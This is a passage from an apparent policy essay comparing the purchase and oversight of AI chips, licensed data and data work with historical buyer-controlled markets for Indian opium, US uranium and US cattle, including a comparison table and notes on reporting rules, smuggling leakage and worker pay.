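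When meatpacking plants are full, even packers that compete fiercely have little reason to bid for more cattle, so cattle prices can fall without any agreement among packers. In 2019 ranchers and beef buyers accused the four largest packers of conspiring since at least January 2015 to pay less for cattle and charge more for beef, as Bolotova describes in *Is There Price Fixing in the U.S. Beef Packing Industry?*. The wide gap between cattle and beef prices has also attracted new packers, which should help ranchers if the new packers survive.

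USDA has good information about the cattle market. A 1999 law requires plants that slaughter at least 125,000 cattle a year to report their purchases and prices to USDA daily. USDA publishes market totals but keeps individual companies' figures confidential. A similar rule for large chip buyers would be workable. But the reports can show a widening gap without giving ranchers another buyer, so better information hasn't been enough to protect them.

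### How AI's inputs compare

| Input | What the buyer's records show | Sellers | Buyer's main aim | Room for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian opium | Weight delivered, but not the true harvest | About 100,000 farmers | Medical supply without diversion | No legal ones, but illegal ones pay far more |
| US uranium | Amount and grade, but not the air in the mine | Hundreds of mines | Material for weapons | None until 1958, and no sales until 1966 |
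| US cattle | Number, weight and price | Hundreds of thousands of farms and ranches | Profit | Legal, but a large plant is expensive |
| AI chips | Number and type, but not what they compute | A few chip designers | Computing power to use or rent out | Open to companies with enough money |
| Licensed data | Contract terms, but not data obtained free | Many owners | Better models | Open, unless a license is exclusive |
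| Data work | Tasks and fees, but not always workers' pay | Many workers, mostly through contractors | Better models | Open |

Chips are much easier to count than opium. Factories record the chips they make, so a regulator can compare production with what buyers report, whereas only the farmer and the headman know what a poppy field produced. Leakage also seems lower. Epoch AI's estimate of the accelerators smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 equals about 1.5 to 8 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The averages above imply that farmers diverted 11 to 18 percent of India's 2004 opium crop.

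However, packers slaughter cattle soon after buying them, while a chip can run for years and change hands several times. Records of first purchases would gradually become a less accurate guide to who holds the chips. The opium treaty deals with this problem by controlling stocks as well as sales, and a chip rule would need to cover resale, export and scrapping.

The treaty's central idea is to have an agency buy the whole opium harvest, which leaves farmers with nothing to sell to anyone else. This doesn't work for data, because even if an agency bought a copy of every archive, the owners could still sell more copies.

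Uranium is the closest parallel for data work, because in both cases the finished product doesn't show how workers were treated. Concentrate from a well-ventilated mine is the same as concentrate from a deadly one, and a correct label looks the same whether the person who wrote it earned $2 an hour or $20. A law could require developers to buy only from contractors that pay workers a set minimum, much as the AEC's pricing rule made mills pay miners its guaranteed price. Contractors have more ways to disguise a worker's hourly pay than mills had to disguise the price of ore, so someone would have to check payrolls.

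The buyers' own aims are a problem for all three AI inputs. The AEC was a public agency with its own doctors and safety engineers, and it still put production ahead of the miners' health. Cloud companies and developers have at least as strong a reason to put growth first. The New York office's experience is particularly relevant to the safety teams that six companies have promised under the White House Accord. Its advice was right, and it controlled the contracts until headquarters took them away. A safety team that can only advise would start with less power than that office had.

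New buyers can enter the chip market more easily than they could enter the older trades. The neoclouds grew large within a few years, and nobody needs a license to order accelerators inside the United States. If a regulator began licensing chip buyers, it would have to keep accepting new applicants to avoid protecting the companies that already had licenses, as the AEC protected the owners of old uranium reserves.
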